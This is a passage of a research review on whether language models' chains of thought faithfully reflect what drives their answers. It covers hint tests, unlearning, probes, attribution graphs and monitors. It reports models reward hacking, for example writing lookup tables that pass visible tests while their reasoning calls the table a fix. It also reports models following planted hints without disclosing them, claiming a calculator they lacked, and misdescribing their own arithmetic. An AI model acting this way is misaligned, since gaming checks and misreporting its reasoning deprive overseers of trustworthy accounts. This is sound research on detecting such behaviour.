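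The second experiment rewarded 4-billion-parameter models for repairing code so that it passed visible tests. With every method, the models soon passed nearly all of these tests but only about 32% of hidden ones, because they often wrote a lookup table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code. After ordinary training, the lookup table almost never appeared in the chain of thought. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made it appear much more often, but the gradient mask did not. The same pattern held for a 12-billion-parameter model.

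None of the methods eliminated the lookup tables, so their main effect was to bring the shortcut into the text, though the reasoning didn't necessarily identify it as a shortcut. In one example from Jia and colleagues, the chains of thought describe the table as "a corrected version" of the program. A reader who trusts that description might miss the shortcut unless they recognize the expected outputs.

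In the third experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without any hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. The model trained with CoT Gradient followed these hints about as often as the ordinarily trained one, and was equally accurate without them. But when it followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly about 90% of the time. With ordinary training, that rate fell as training continued. This is the most encouraging of the three results, because the model had never seen such hints in training. However, they tested only one fairly small model, and they didn't test the two masks on this task because of the compute required.

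### Prompt information at the positions of the reasoning

Traces of the prompt in the activations at the reasoning positions complicate both swapping and masking.

Pasting the fan paragraph into a prompt without the professor line removes any trace of the professor, so the NIE measures only the influence of the words. The NDE includes the direct influence of the professor line and the influence of any traces it leaves at the positions of the wool paragraph.

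Traces at the positions of the fan paragraph can exist only when the professor line and the fan paragraph are both present, so they affect only the 0.80 in the table, and any contribution they make is part of the interaction. The 71% figure includes the whole interaction in the text's effect, so part of it may come from information that no reader could find in the words. Leaving the interaction out entirely could also be wrong, because the words may be more persuasive when the model also has access to the professor's opinion.

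The mask for KL-DE stops the answer from attending to the prompt, but the reasoning positions can still attend to it. Information about the professor could travel from the prompt to the activations at "moving air", and from there to the answer, without affecting the score. KL-DE could therefore be near zero, suggesting complete reasoning, even though a hint that the reasoning never mentions determined the answer. KL-Nec doesn't have this problem because the prompt comes before the reasoning, so the prompt positions can't store information from the reasoning.

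Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that reasoning positions receive information about the hint. They applied the logit lens to attention-layer outputs in chains that never mentioned the hint, and looked for positions where a hint-related word ranked in the top five at any layer. These positions were often near the word "answer", after contrasting words such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. For Llama 3.2 3B under the professor hint, the signal peaked between layers 20 and 25.

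Zaman and Srivastava selected those positions because a hint-related word appeared there, so the result doesn't show how common such traces are. They acknowledge that it also doesn't show that the answer depended on the traces. The patterns varied between models, and they found none in Gemma on OpenbookQA or ARC-Easy under the metadata hint. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that blocking the answer's attention to the prompt closes the bypass route. Jia and colleagues did not measure how much information gets around their mask.

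The same mask can also block too much. If the model can't refer back to the options for the letter that matches the fan, its answer may change drastically, and KL-DE will be high even when there is no shortcut. Grad-DE also counts this ordinary reading of the question as direct influence. But it does detect traces at the reasoning positions, because a small change to a prompt token can affect the answer through the activations at every later position.

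Researchers could isolate those traces by combining the two approaches. They would keep the keys and values that the model computed for the fan paragraph with the professor line present, but replace those for the prompt with ones computed without it. This resembles the transplants that Brauer and colleagues performed with dots. If the probability of B were then 0.60, the hint's total effect would divide as follows:

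| Change | Probability of B | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the wool paragraph with the fan paragraph, in a prompt without the hint | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Restore the traces of the hint at the fan paragraph's positions | 0.35 to 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Restore the hint in the prompt | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.20 |

This comparison would separate what a reader can see in the reasoning from what the model has stored at the same positions. It would not remove the ambiguity about interactions, because the increases might depend on the order of the changes. Neither Zaman and Srivastava nor Jia and colleagues ran this comparison.

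### Influence through the text is not disclosure

In the mercury example, readers can see from the reasoning that the model's answer may depend on mercury's viscosity, but not that the model might have described the viscosity differently if a professor hadn't favoured the other answer. The nonzero NIEs are still good evidence that the reasoning wasn't purely post-hoc, which is how Zaman and Srivastava use them.

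Mediation analysis also requires researchers to choose which influence to trace, because they have to run the model with and without it. They can easily remove a line they added themselves. If the model chose the wool scarf partly because of a half-remembered quiz answer, there would be no line to delete. Altering the question until it no longer triggered the memory would probably also change the reasoning that the question legitimately calls for.

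Jia and colleagues' measures don't require this choice, but they can't identify the influence. Recalling the quiz answer would count toward the prompt's direct effect, because reading the question triggers the memory. Looking up which letter belongs to the scarf would also count toward it, and the score would be the same whichever of the two had produced it.

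## What do a model's internal activations show about the unstated part?

The scores Jia and colleagues developed can't identify what influenced an answer, but examining the model's activations might. Researchers do this mainly with probes and attribution graphs. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the model's eventual answer, from its activations. An attribution graph maps the internal features that drove a particular output.

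### What a probe can read

To build a probe, researchers run a model on many multiple-choice questions, save its activations as it reasons, and train a classifier on them to predict the letter the model finally chose. They can then apply the probe partway through the model's reasoning on a new question. If the probe confidently predicts C after the first sentence about wool, the activations at that point already contain information pointing to C.

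The probe doesn't show where that information came from. It would make the same prediction whether the model recalled a quiz answer, picked up the professor's suggestion or worked out the physics immediately. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe is trained to find anything that predicts the answer.

A probe's design affects what it finds, so information may be present in a model's activations even when a simple probe fails to detect it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used attention probes, which combine activations from all positions in the text so far using learned weights. Their best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy on new exam questions, averaged over all points in the text. A linear probe, which reads one position at a time, reached 32%, compared with about 25% for guessing among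 four options.

A more powerful probe might work out part of the answer by itself. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it reached only 28% accuracy. This check is weak because any probe trained on random labels would fail on new questions, however much it could compute. Forced answering, in which the model answers from truncated reasoning, is more reassuring because the model itself produces the answer. When the forced answer and the probe disagreed at the start of R1's text, the forced answer matched R1's final choice more often.

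### Easy and hard questions in "Reasoning Theater"

Boppana and colleagues compared the probes and forced answers with a monitor, a separate language model that reads only the question and the reasoning so far. They told the monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to predict the final answer without solving the question, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to return "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour any answer.

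The researchers call reasoning *performative* when a model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing this. Informally, they measure performativity as the gap in accuracy between the monitor and the other two methods at the same point. Most of the team works at Goodfire, whose summary of the study, *Reasoning Theater*, explains that the term isn't meant to imply deception.

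The main models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. For each combination, Boppana and colleagues calculated a performativity rate, the average difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy and the other method's accuracy rise along the chain.

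| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the easier questions, the probe and forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In one example, R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident in the final answer before the reasoning began, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the harder questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually, which Boppana and colleagues interpret as a sign of genuine reasoning.

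The rate compares the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy, so it can be near zero even when there is a gap between them. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% over the chain while the monitor's rises from 20% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the rate is 0.6. If the probe's accuracy instead rose from 50% to 90% and the monitor's from 10% to 50%, the rate would be zero, although the probe stayed 40 points ahead throughout.

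R1's final answers to the hard GPQA-Diamond questions were also partly predictable before it reasoned. At that point, at least one of the probe and the forced answer matched the final answer on about 60% of questions, compared with 44% expected from two independent random guesses. R1's written reasoning on these questions may therefore often have added to an existing leaning, which would be consistent with mixed reliance.

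The size of the gap also depends on the monitor's instructions. The monitor was told to be cautious, so it could return "N/A" even when the text contained everything needed to infer the answer. The gap shows that the model hadn't yet announced a preference, but the words written so far may still have influenced that preference.

Smaller models' activations seemed to contain less information about the answer at the start of reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the average accuracy of the best probe fell from 88% for the full R1 to 73% for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 55% for one with 1.5 billion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not reproduce early decodability in the 7-billion-parameter version. The paper doesn't treat this result as a contradiction because its probe could read only 64 tokens at a time.

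Boppana and colleagues also examined places where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 R1 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These chains contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This difference of roughly two to one is much weaker than the abstract's claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. The moments also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. For R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift, while for GPT-OSS they seemed to come before it, and these patterns changed with the size of the window used to look for them.

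### When a preference settles before the model states it

A probe's prediction needn't match what the model would currently answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, therefore measured the model's own preference directly. For a yes-or-no question, they calculated

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

at every token before the model stated its verdict. S(yes) is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to a fixed set of ways of continuing with "yes", and S(no) is the same for "no". If these are the only two options, δ is the log-odds of "yes", so it's the same kind of quantity as L in the early-answering curve.

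They count the model as committed at the first token where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (88% confidence), as long as δ never favours the other answer afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens from that point until a program can read the answer from the text.

In most of their tests, Qwen3-4B had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, in a five-line response that ended with a verdict. Across three versions of this task, the verdict became readable after 41 to 54 tokens on average, and the model's preference settled an average of 17 to 20 tokens before that. When the model instead had to say whether one sum was larger than another, the verdict became readable after about 37 tokens and the mean lead was 31, so the preference had usually settled within the first few words. The model got only 84% of these comparisons right. On eight that it got wrong, its preference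 settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before the verdict became readable. δ therefore tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

The lead may overstate how much the text leaves out. If an earlier line gives the sum as 24, a person can already tell that the sum is even, but a program that searches for a verdict won't detect the answer until the word "yes" appears. In a replication with stricter formatting, the lead was still positive but shorter. The templates were also much simpler than ordinary reasoning.

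The point at which a preference settles doesn't show what produced it. For example, the preference settles after the third sentence in both stories X and Y, but the words contribute much less to it in story Y.

### Does the text after an early leaning still matter?

Even when a probe can predict the answer partway through the reasoning, the remaining steps may still affect it. Zhang and colleagues make this point explicitly about their own results, writing that an early settling point doesn't prove that the later text is causally irrelevant. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), however, describes the finding of Scalena and colleagues as a boundary after which further steps are "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no effect on the answer.

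The model may not use the information that a probe finds. Wang treats probe results as evidence only about timing unless an intervention confirms that the information has an effect. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for this caution. Probes could read the carries in an arithmetic problem from the activations, but the answer the model gave when asked directly kept changing along the reasoning chain and usually became stably correct only near the end.

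Interventions suggest that models use some of these early signals. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a probe could predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Pushing them in a direction taken from an unrelated task never changed the decision. However, the reasoning often went on to justify the new decision, so the push may have worked partly by changing the text, and the result doesn't show that the early signal affects the decision independently of the written reasoning.

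*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* instead removed the direction associated with the answer token from the model's hidden states. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on a mathematics benchmark, and in up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on a logical reasoning test. For the DeepSeek-R1 model, the effect peaked in late layers, where removing the direction may simply make that token harder to produce. Zhang and colleagues also shifted the activations, but this changed δ only slightly and rarely changed the answer.

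Later text can also reverse an early leaning. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, R1 had to predict the output of a short Python program. The probe reached 90% confidence in option B, which would be right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured how often such reversals occur when agents choose actions. Even when the model gave its eventual action a probability above 0.9, its preference switched at least once more before the end 8.9% of the time.

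Finally, the later text may strengthen a preference without changing it. Suppose δ is 2 when the preference settles and 5 when the model answers. If the model samples its answers, the text in between has reduced the chance of the other answer from about 12% to 0.7%. The commitment time does not capture this change.

Much of R1's later text evidently did little for accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This cut tokens by 68% on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97% of the original accuracy, and by 33% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss. But the small loss on MMLU-Redux suggests that the skipped text mattered on some questions, and on GPQA-Diamond, stopping early could have corrected some answers and made as many others wrong.

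### Attribution graphs and two-digit addition

Unlike a probe, an attribution graph is meant to show how a model reached its output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for part of the original network. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or "a number ending in 5". For a given prompt, the graph links the active features, shows how strongly each influences the next, and ends at the word the model produces.

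The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirms that the intermediate step affected the answer. The graph also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a two-step inference and a shortcut both supported the same answer, and neither appeared in the model's written output.

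Their best-known example is 36 + 59. One path estimates the total at roughly 92. Another uses only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Assigning each path a percentage of the answer would make little sense, because one determines the approximate size and the other determines the last digit.

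Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model did. Where the replacement model doesn't match the original model, the graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one part of a prompt and not another. The examples show that these mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

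### Explanations given afterwards and reasoning written beforehand

After Claude answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows no sign of it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

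Claude wrote this inaccurate explanation after the answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought and couldn't have influenced the answer. If Claude had first written that 6 + 9 = 15 and that it should carry the 1, it could have read those words when producing 95 and might have used them. The explanation shows that Claude can misdescribe its own computation. It doesn't show how Claude adds when it works in writing, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful.

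Lindsey and colleagues also studied reasoning that came before the answer. In one problem, Claude had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and then multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph indicates that it got this by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

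For comparison, Lindsey and colleagues asked for the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Claude calculating the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. In a third case, they asked for the cosine without suggesting an answer, and Claude claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no evidence of a real calculation, although they can't rule out that their method missed one.

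The cosine problem is a clear example of a hint that shapes the written reasoning. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives 4, so Claude may have gotten its final answer from the written calculation, even though the 0.8 came from the hint. It may also have copied the 4 directly from the user's message. The graph shows how Claude chose 0.8, but not how much the calculation and the user's message each contributed to the final 4.

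### Comparing internal states with the visible reasoning

Attribution graphs require close study of one prompt at a time. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes VERITAS, a more automatic method that follows a model's internal states through a whole chain of thought. It translates each state into words with the Jacobian lens, which, unlike the logit lens, estimates how the remaining layers would typically transform the state before the model produces a word.

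VERITAS starts with pairs of chains that answer the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful. It divides each chain into five phases and calculates how the average internal state differs between the two at each layer and phase. It then finds words whose directions in the lens match that difference. For a new chain, it measures how strongly the states align with those words, where they align and how the alignment changes. A simple classifier uses these measurements to predict its label.

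Wang and colleagues also projected the visible words into the same space for one set of questions. The internal and visible paths followed more similar trends in faithful chains than in unfaithful ones, particularly near the end. Across five datasets, the full method averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is chance. The best alternatives scored 0.655 and 0.644. The full method's scores ranged from above 0.85 on a set of chains that all followed a misleading hint to below 0.65 on difficult biomedical questions.

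However, most of the internal states come from a model that didn't write the reasoning. Ten models wrote the chains that follow hints, and four wrote the others, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues fed the text through Qwen or Llama and analysed that model's activations as it read. Those activations can't contain what GPT-4o-mini computed but didn't write down.

VERITAS may therefore be detecting properties of the text. In the hint dataset, a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, and the most informative words included "text", "provided" and "statement", which might well appear in such an acknowledgement. Language models that judged the text directly did worse, but Wang and colleagues used only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. To show that VERITAS finds hidden computation, they would need to test it on chains from the same model whose activations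 they analyse.

### Do internal methods give each route a share?

No internal method yet measures how much of an answer comes from the stated reasoning and how much bypasses it. A probe's 88% accuracy is how often it predicts answers correctly, and a 17-token lead is a distance in the text. VERITAS outputs the probability that a reasoning chain deserves the label "faithful", so 0.5 would mean that the classifier is unsure, not that half the answer came from the stated reasoning.

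Attribution graphs come closest to measuring how much a model relies on its stated reasoning. Their connections have numerical strengths, so researchers could in principle add up the influence that leads back to the prompt and compare it with the influence that leads back to the words of the reasoning. But the totals would leave out the error terms and the computation that determines where the model attends. Researchers would also have to separate the influence of the words themselves from that of prompt information stored at the words' positions.

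Even if a graph accurately measures how strongly each feature contributes, those strengths might not show how much of the answer depends on each one. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that another team had trained to exploit known flaws in a scoring system, one of which was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for a one-word answer naming the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features representing the scoring flaws contributed only weakly, less than general recipe features did. Yet when the researchers suppressed the scoring-flaw features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

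## Why does a faithful-or-unfaithful verdict misdescribe mixed reliance?

Many studies label each chain of thought faithful or unfaithful and report how many got each label, without trying to measure how much the stated reasoning and the shortcut each contributed to an answer. If a model chose the wool scarf partly because of what it wrote about trapped air and partly because of the professor, its chain can get either label, or both, depending on which tests the researchers run.

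### The hint test

Most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on the hint test. A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava score the chain 1 (faithful) if it expresses the hint and 0 (unfaithful) if it doesn't. They exclude questions where the model didn't switch.

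Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the 2023 experiments, which reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

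In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested how often two reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used. According to Anthropic's summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For more troubling hints, such as a prompt saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems raised its disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they disclosed it less than 2% of the time.

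Newer models have scored higher. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the suggested answer, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests the difference may be due to more explicit hints, a possible change in the hosted model, and a judge that accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

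The verdict depends heavily on the judge. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether each chain depended on the hint to reach its answer, and compared the results with those of an automated pipeline. The pipeline first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and passed only the remaining chains to a panel of language models. For the professor hint, Sonnet classified 53.9% of chains as faithful, while the pipeline classified 97.3% as faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with Sonnet as the judge and first with the pipeline. Young also cites a companion study in which agreement between classifiers on the professor hint was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

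Even with a perfect judge, the disclosure rate would depend on the hint. In Young's experiment, models disclosed a hint presented as an answer obtained without authorization 79.4% of the time, but one presented as their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A disclosure rate therefore describes a model's behaviour with a particular kind of cue, and can't be assumed to apply to others, such as a half-remembered quiz answer that nobody put in the prompt.

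### Failing on one omission, passing on one step

The hint test checks only whether a chain mentions one influential factor, the planted hint. A chain that leaves out the hint fails even if everything else in it shaped the answer. It can also pass while leaving out five other influences, as long as it mentions the hint.

The unlearning test has the opposite rule. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) object that deleting a sentence from a chain of thought doesn't delete the knowledge behind it. Without the sentence about trapped air, the model can still recall the fact from its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They therefore try to remove the knowledge from the parameters.

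They divide a chain into sentences and take each in turn. Starting from the original model, they train it for five rounds to make that sentence's content words less likely, while limiting other changes. They then ask the modified model the question and have it answer directly, with no written reasoning. If r_i is the i-th step, y the original answer and y_i the answer after unlearning that step, the score is

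FF-HARD = 1 if y_i ≠ y for at least one step r_i, and 0 otherwise.

One sentence is enough for the whole chain to be judged faithful. The other sentences may have had no effect on the answer, and the chain may have left out something that affected the answer more than any sentence in it did. It is also hard to guess which sentence made the difference. In a study of 100 examples, the effect of unlearning a step correlated at only 0.15 with people's ratings of how well the step supported the answer.

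Tutek and colleagues treat their pass rate as a lower bound on how often chains are faithful. A chain can fail the test because the explanation was unfaithful, the unlearning missed the relevant knowledge, or the model had several valid ways to reach the answer and unlearning one left the others intact.

The rate can also be too high, because a chain passes if any one of several attempts changes the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning a step also changed about 2% to 4% of answers to other questions from the same dataset. If each of five steps had a 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 14% of chains would pass even if none of their steps mattered. Tutek and colleagues found that chains passed more often when the unlearning was more effective, with an average correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, but stronger unlearning also damages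 the model more, which would change more answers too.

Graded versions of the test lose less information. Tutek and colleagues also record how much probability each answer loses when they unlearn a step. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, count the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. If unlearning only one step of a five-step chain changes the answer, the chain scores the maximum of 1 under the original rule and 0.2 under theirs. Neither version shows what the chain left out because, as Sun and colleagues point out, the method can only examine knowledge that the chain states.

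### The professor example under both rules

The same answer can fail the hint test and pass the unlearning test. Suppose the log-odds of C start at −2, and the model picks C whenever they are above zero. The model's knowledge that trapped air slows heat raises them, and so does the professor line. For simplicity, neither effect depends on whether the model writes anything first, and unlearning removes the knowledge completely. The chain of thought explains the physics of wool and never mentions the professor.

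| Added by knowledge about wool | Added by the professor line | Hint test | Unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| 1.9 | 0.2 | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | Not scored | Faithful |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

When each source adds 1.5, removing either one changes the answer, as in the earlier threshold example. The chain therefore fails the hint test because it doesn't mention the professor, but passes the unlearning test because the answer depended on the fact about trapped air.

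The pair of labels stays the same whether the knowledge supplies 10%, 50% or 90% of the total increase. When the knowledge adds 1.5 and the professor adds 2.5, the knowledge supplies 38% of the increase, but the chain now fails the unlearning test because the professor's support alone is enough for the model to choose C. When the knowledge adds 2.5 and the professor adds 1.5, the model would have chosen C without the professor, so the hint test excludes the case, even though the professor raised the probability of C from 62% to 88%.

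The labels therefore depend on whether each source was enough to change the answer, and even together they don't show how much the model relied on each. In the 50–50 case, someone who saw only "unfaithful" might wrongly conclude that the physics had no effect on the answer, and someone who saw only "faithful" might wrongly conclude that nothing else did.

### Three tests on the same chains

Zaman and Srivastava ran several tests on the same chains of thought, using the three smaller models, three question sets and three kinds of hint from their mediation experiments. For every combination, the hint test labelled about 80% or more of the chains behind switched answers as unfaithful. They then ran two more tests on the chains that had failed.

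The filler-token test kept the hinted question but replaced the chain of thought with three dots, and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. Pass rates varied widely among both smaller and larger models. With Llama 3.2 3B, 58 of 95 chains passed for the black-squares hint on ARC-Easy, while none of Gemma's 83 chains passed for the professor hint on StrategyQA. Among the larger models, 47 of 65 chains from Qwen-3-32B passed for the black-squares hint on OpenbookQA, but only 1 of 471 from Llama 3.3 70B passed for the metadata hint on the same dataset.

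In the unlearning test, between 57% (43 of 76) and 97% (33 of 34) of the Llama 3.2 3B chains that could be evaluated passed, depending on the hint and question set. Gemma mostly did worse, and all 83 of its professor chains on StrategyQA failed again. The percentages for Llama 3 8B mean little because some of its groups had five chains or fewer, and one had none.

The two extra tests tend to pass different chains, so they don't confirm each other. The unlearning test requires the model to give the same answer with and without its reasoning, so Zaman and Srivastava could apply it only where the model already chose the hinted answer without writing anything. In those cases, replacing the chain with dots will usually leave the answer unchanged, so the chain will fail the filler test. Consistent with this, 58 of the 95 black-squares chains on ARC-Easy passed the filler test and 34 were eligible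 for unlearning, for a total of 92.

Of those 34 chains, 33 passed the unlearning test. If none of them also passed the filler test, then 91 of the 95 chains passed at least one test, although the hint test had labelled all 95 unfaithful. A researcher who accepts any passed test as proof of faithfulness would call almost all the chains faithful, while one who requires a chain to pass every test would call none faithful.

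The tests also measure different things. The hint test measures whether the model discloses a hint it used, and the filler test measures whether its answer depends on the written reasoning. The unlearning test measures whether the model draws on the knowledge in a step when it answers without writing out its reasoning. It can't show whether the written step affected the answer, because the model never reads that step during the test. A chain could pass if the model worked out the answer internally and then wrote down the same facts as an explanation.

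The choice of test can also change how two models compare. On StrategyQA, Tutek and colleagues found that 71% of Llama-3.2-3B's chains passed the unlearning test, compared with 22% for Microsoft's Phi-3. When they instead added mistakes to the chains, the answer changed for 48% of Llama's chains and 50% of Phi-3's.

Sun and colleagues checked whether training a model to do better on one test also improved its scores on others. They left out the hint test because its results depend too much on how researchers identify an acknowledgement. In 24 of 30 comparisons on OpenbookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, training on the unlearning score improved the scores based on altering the text or on comparing which parts of the question mattered. Among the tests that alter the text, such as truncation and added mistakes, training on one improved another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenbookQA and 51 of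 72 on LogiQA. The scores seem to be related, but not closely enough for one to replace the others.

### Sampling until the hint appears

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many chains that fail the hint test are merely incomplete. A chain compresses a large, distributed computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. If that is why the hint is missing, they reason, the model should mention it when it gets more chances to explain itself. They took more samples rather than asking for longer chains, because models often stop early and forcing them to continue might make them behave abnormally.

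For each question with a hint, they generated 128 chains and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. Let n be the number they kept and c the number of those that mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k chains drawn from the n mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. They averaged this over questions with at least 32 usable chains.

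With the professor hint, Gemma's score reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With black squares or metadata, all three small models' scores barely rose. Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar contrast between hints. Qwen-3-32B's score rose with all three hints, but most with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

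If each chain had the same 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 chains would mention him about 90% of the time, giving a score of about 0.9. A user who reads only one chain would miss the professor's influence in 87% of cases.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge another objection, that faithful@k may be cherry-picking. The hint may shape the reasoning every time while the model only sometimes mentions it, or the model may be faithful only occasionally and the score picks out those occasions. They admit that the score can't be used to tell which is true for a single question, but they offer three reasons to prefer the first explanation, incompleteness.

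The score's steady rise with k doesn't distinguish incomplete disclosure from random faithfulness, though it has been cited as evidence for the former over the latter. The formula guarantees that the score never falls as k grows, and the score rises whenever some of the kept chains mention the hint and others don't. A model that disclosed the hint purely at random would therefore produce the same kind of curve.

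They also argue that random faithfulness would make the scores for all three hints grow similarly, differing only in their starting rates. But different starting rates are enough to explain much of the contrast. In the single-chain test, Gemma disclosed the professor hint in 17% to 20% of cases, depending on the question set. With independent samples at those rates, the score would reach 0.95 to 0.97 at k = 16, or somewhat less if the rates varied between questions. Gemma disclosed the metadata hint in only about 0.5% of cases, which would give a score of just 0.08 at the same k. Random disclosure would therefore produce one steep curve and one that looks almost flat.

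Their remaining argument draws on the mediation results described earlier, which are better evidence that the written reasoning mattered. However, something can influence the answer through the text without being disclosed in it.

The language model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint was also unreliable on individual chains. Zaman and Srivastava compared its decisions with their own on 100 chains. It agreed with them 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These figures correspond to 5 correct detections, 9 false alarms and 11 misses. Because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel, the judge counted 14 chains as acknowledging the hint, close to the 16 they found, so the high overall rate of unfaithful labels is probably about right.

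The judge's errors don't cancel in faithful@k, because a single false alarm among the k chains counts as a success. The judge raised a false alarm on 9 of the 84 chains that didn't acknowledge the hint, or 11%. If its errors were independent, 16 chains that never acknowledged the hint would still produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time, which is close to Gemma's score with the professor hint. The judge can't have made this mistake so often with the other hints, because their curves are nearly flat, and its errors on chains for the same question probably aren't independent. Still, false alarms may explain much of the steep rise in Gemma's curve for the professor hint.

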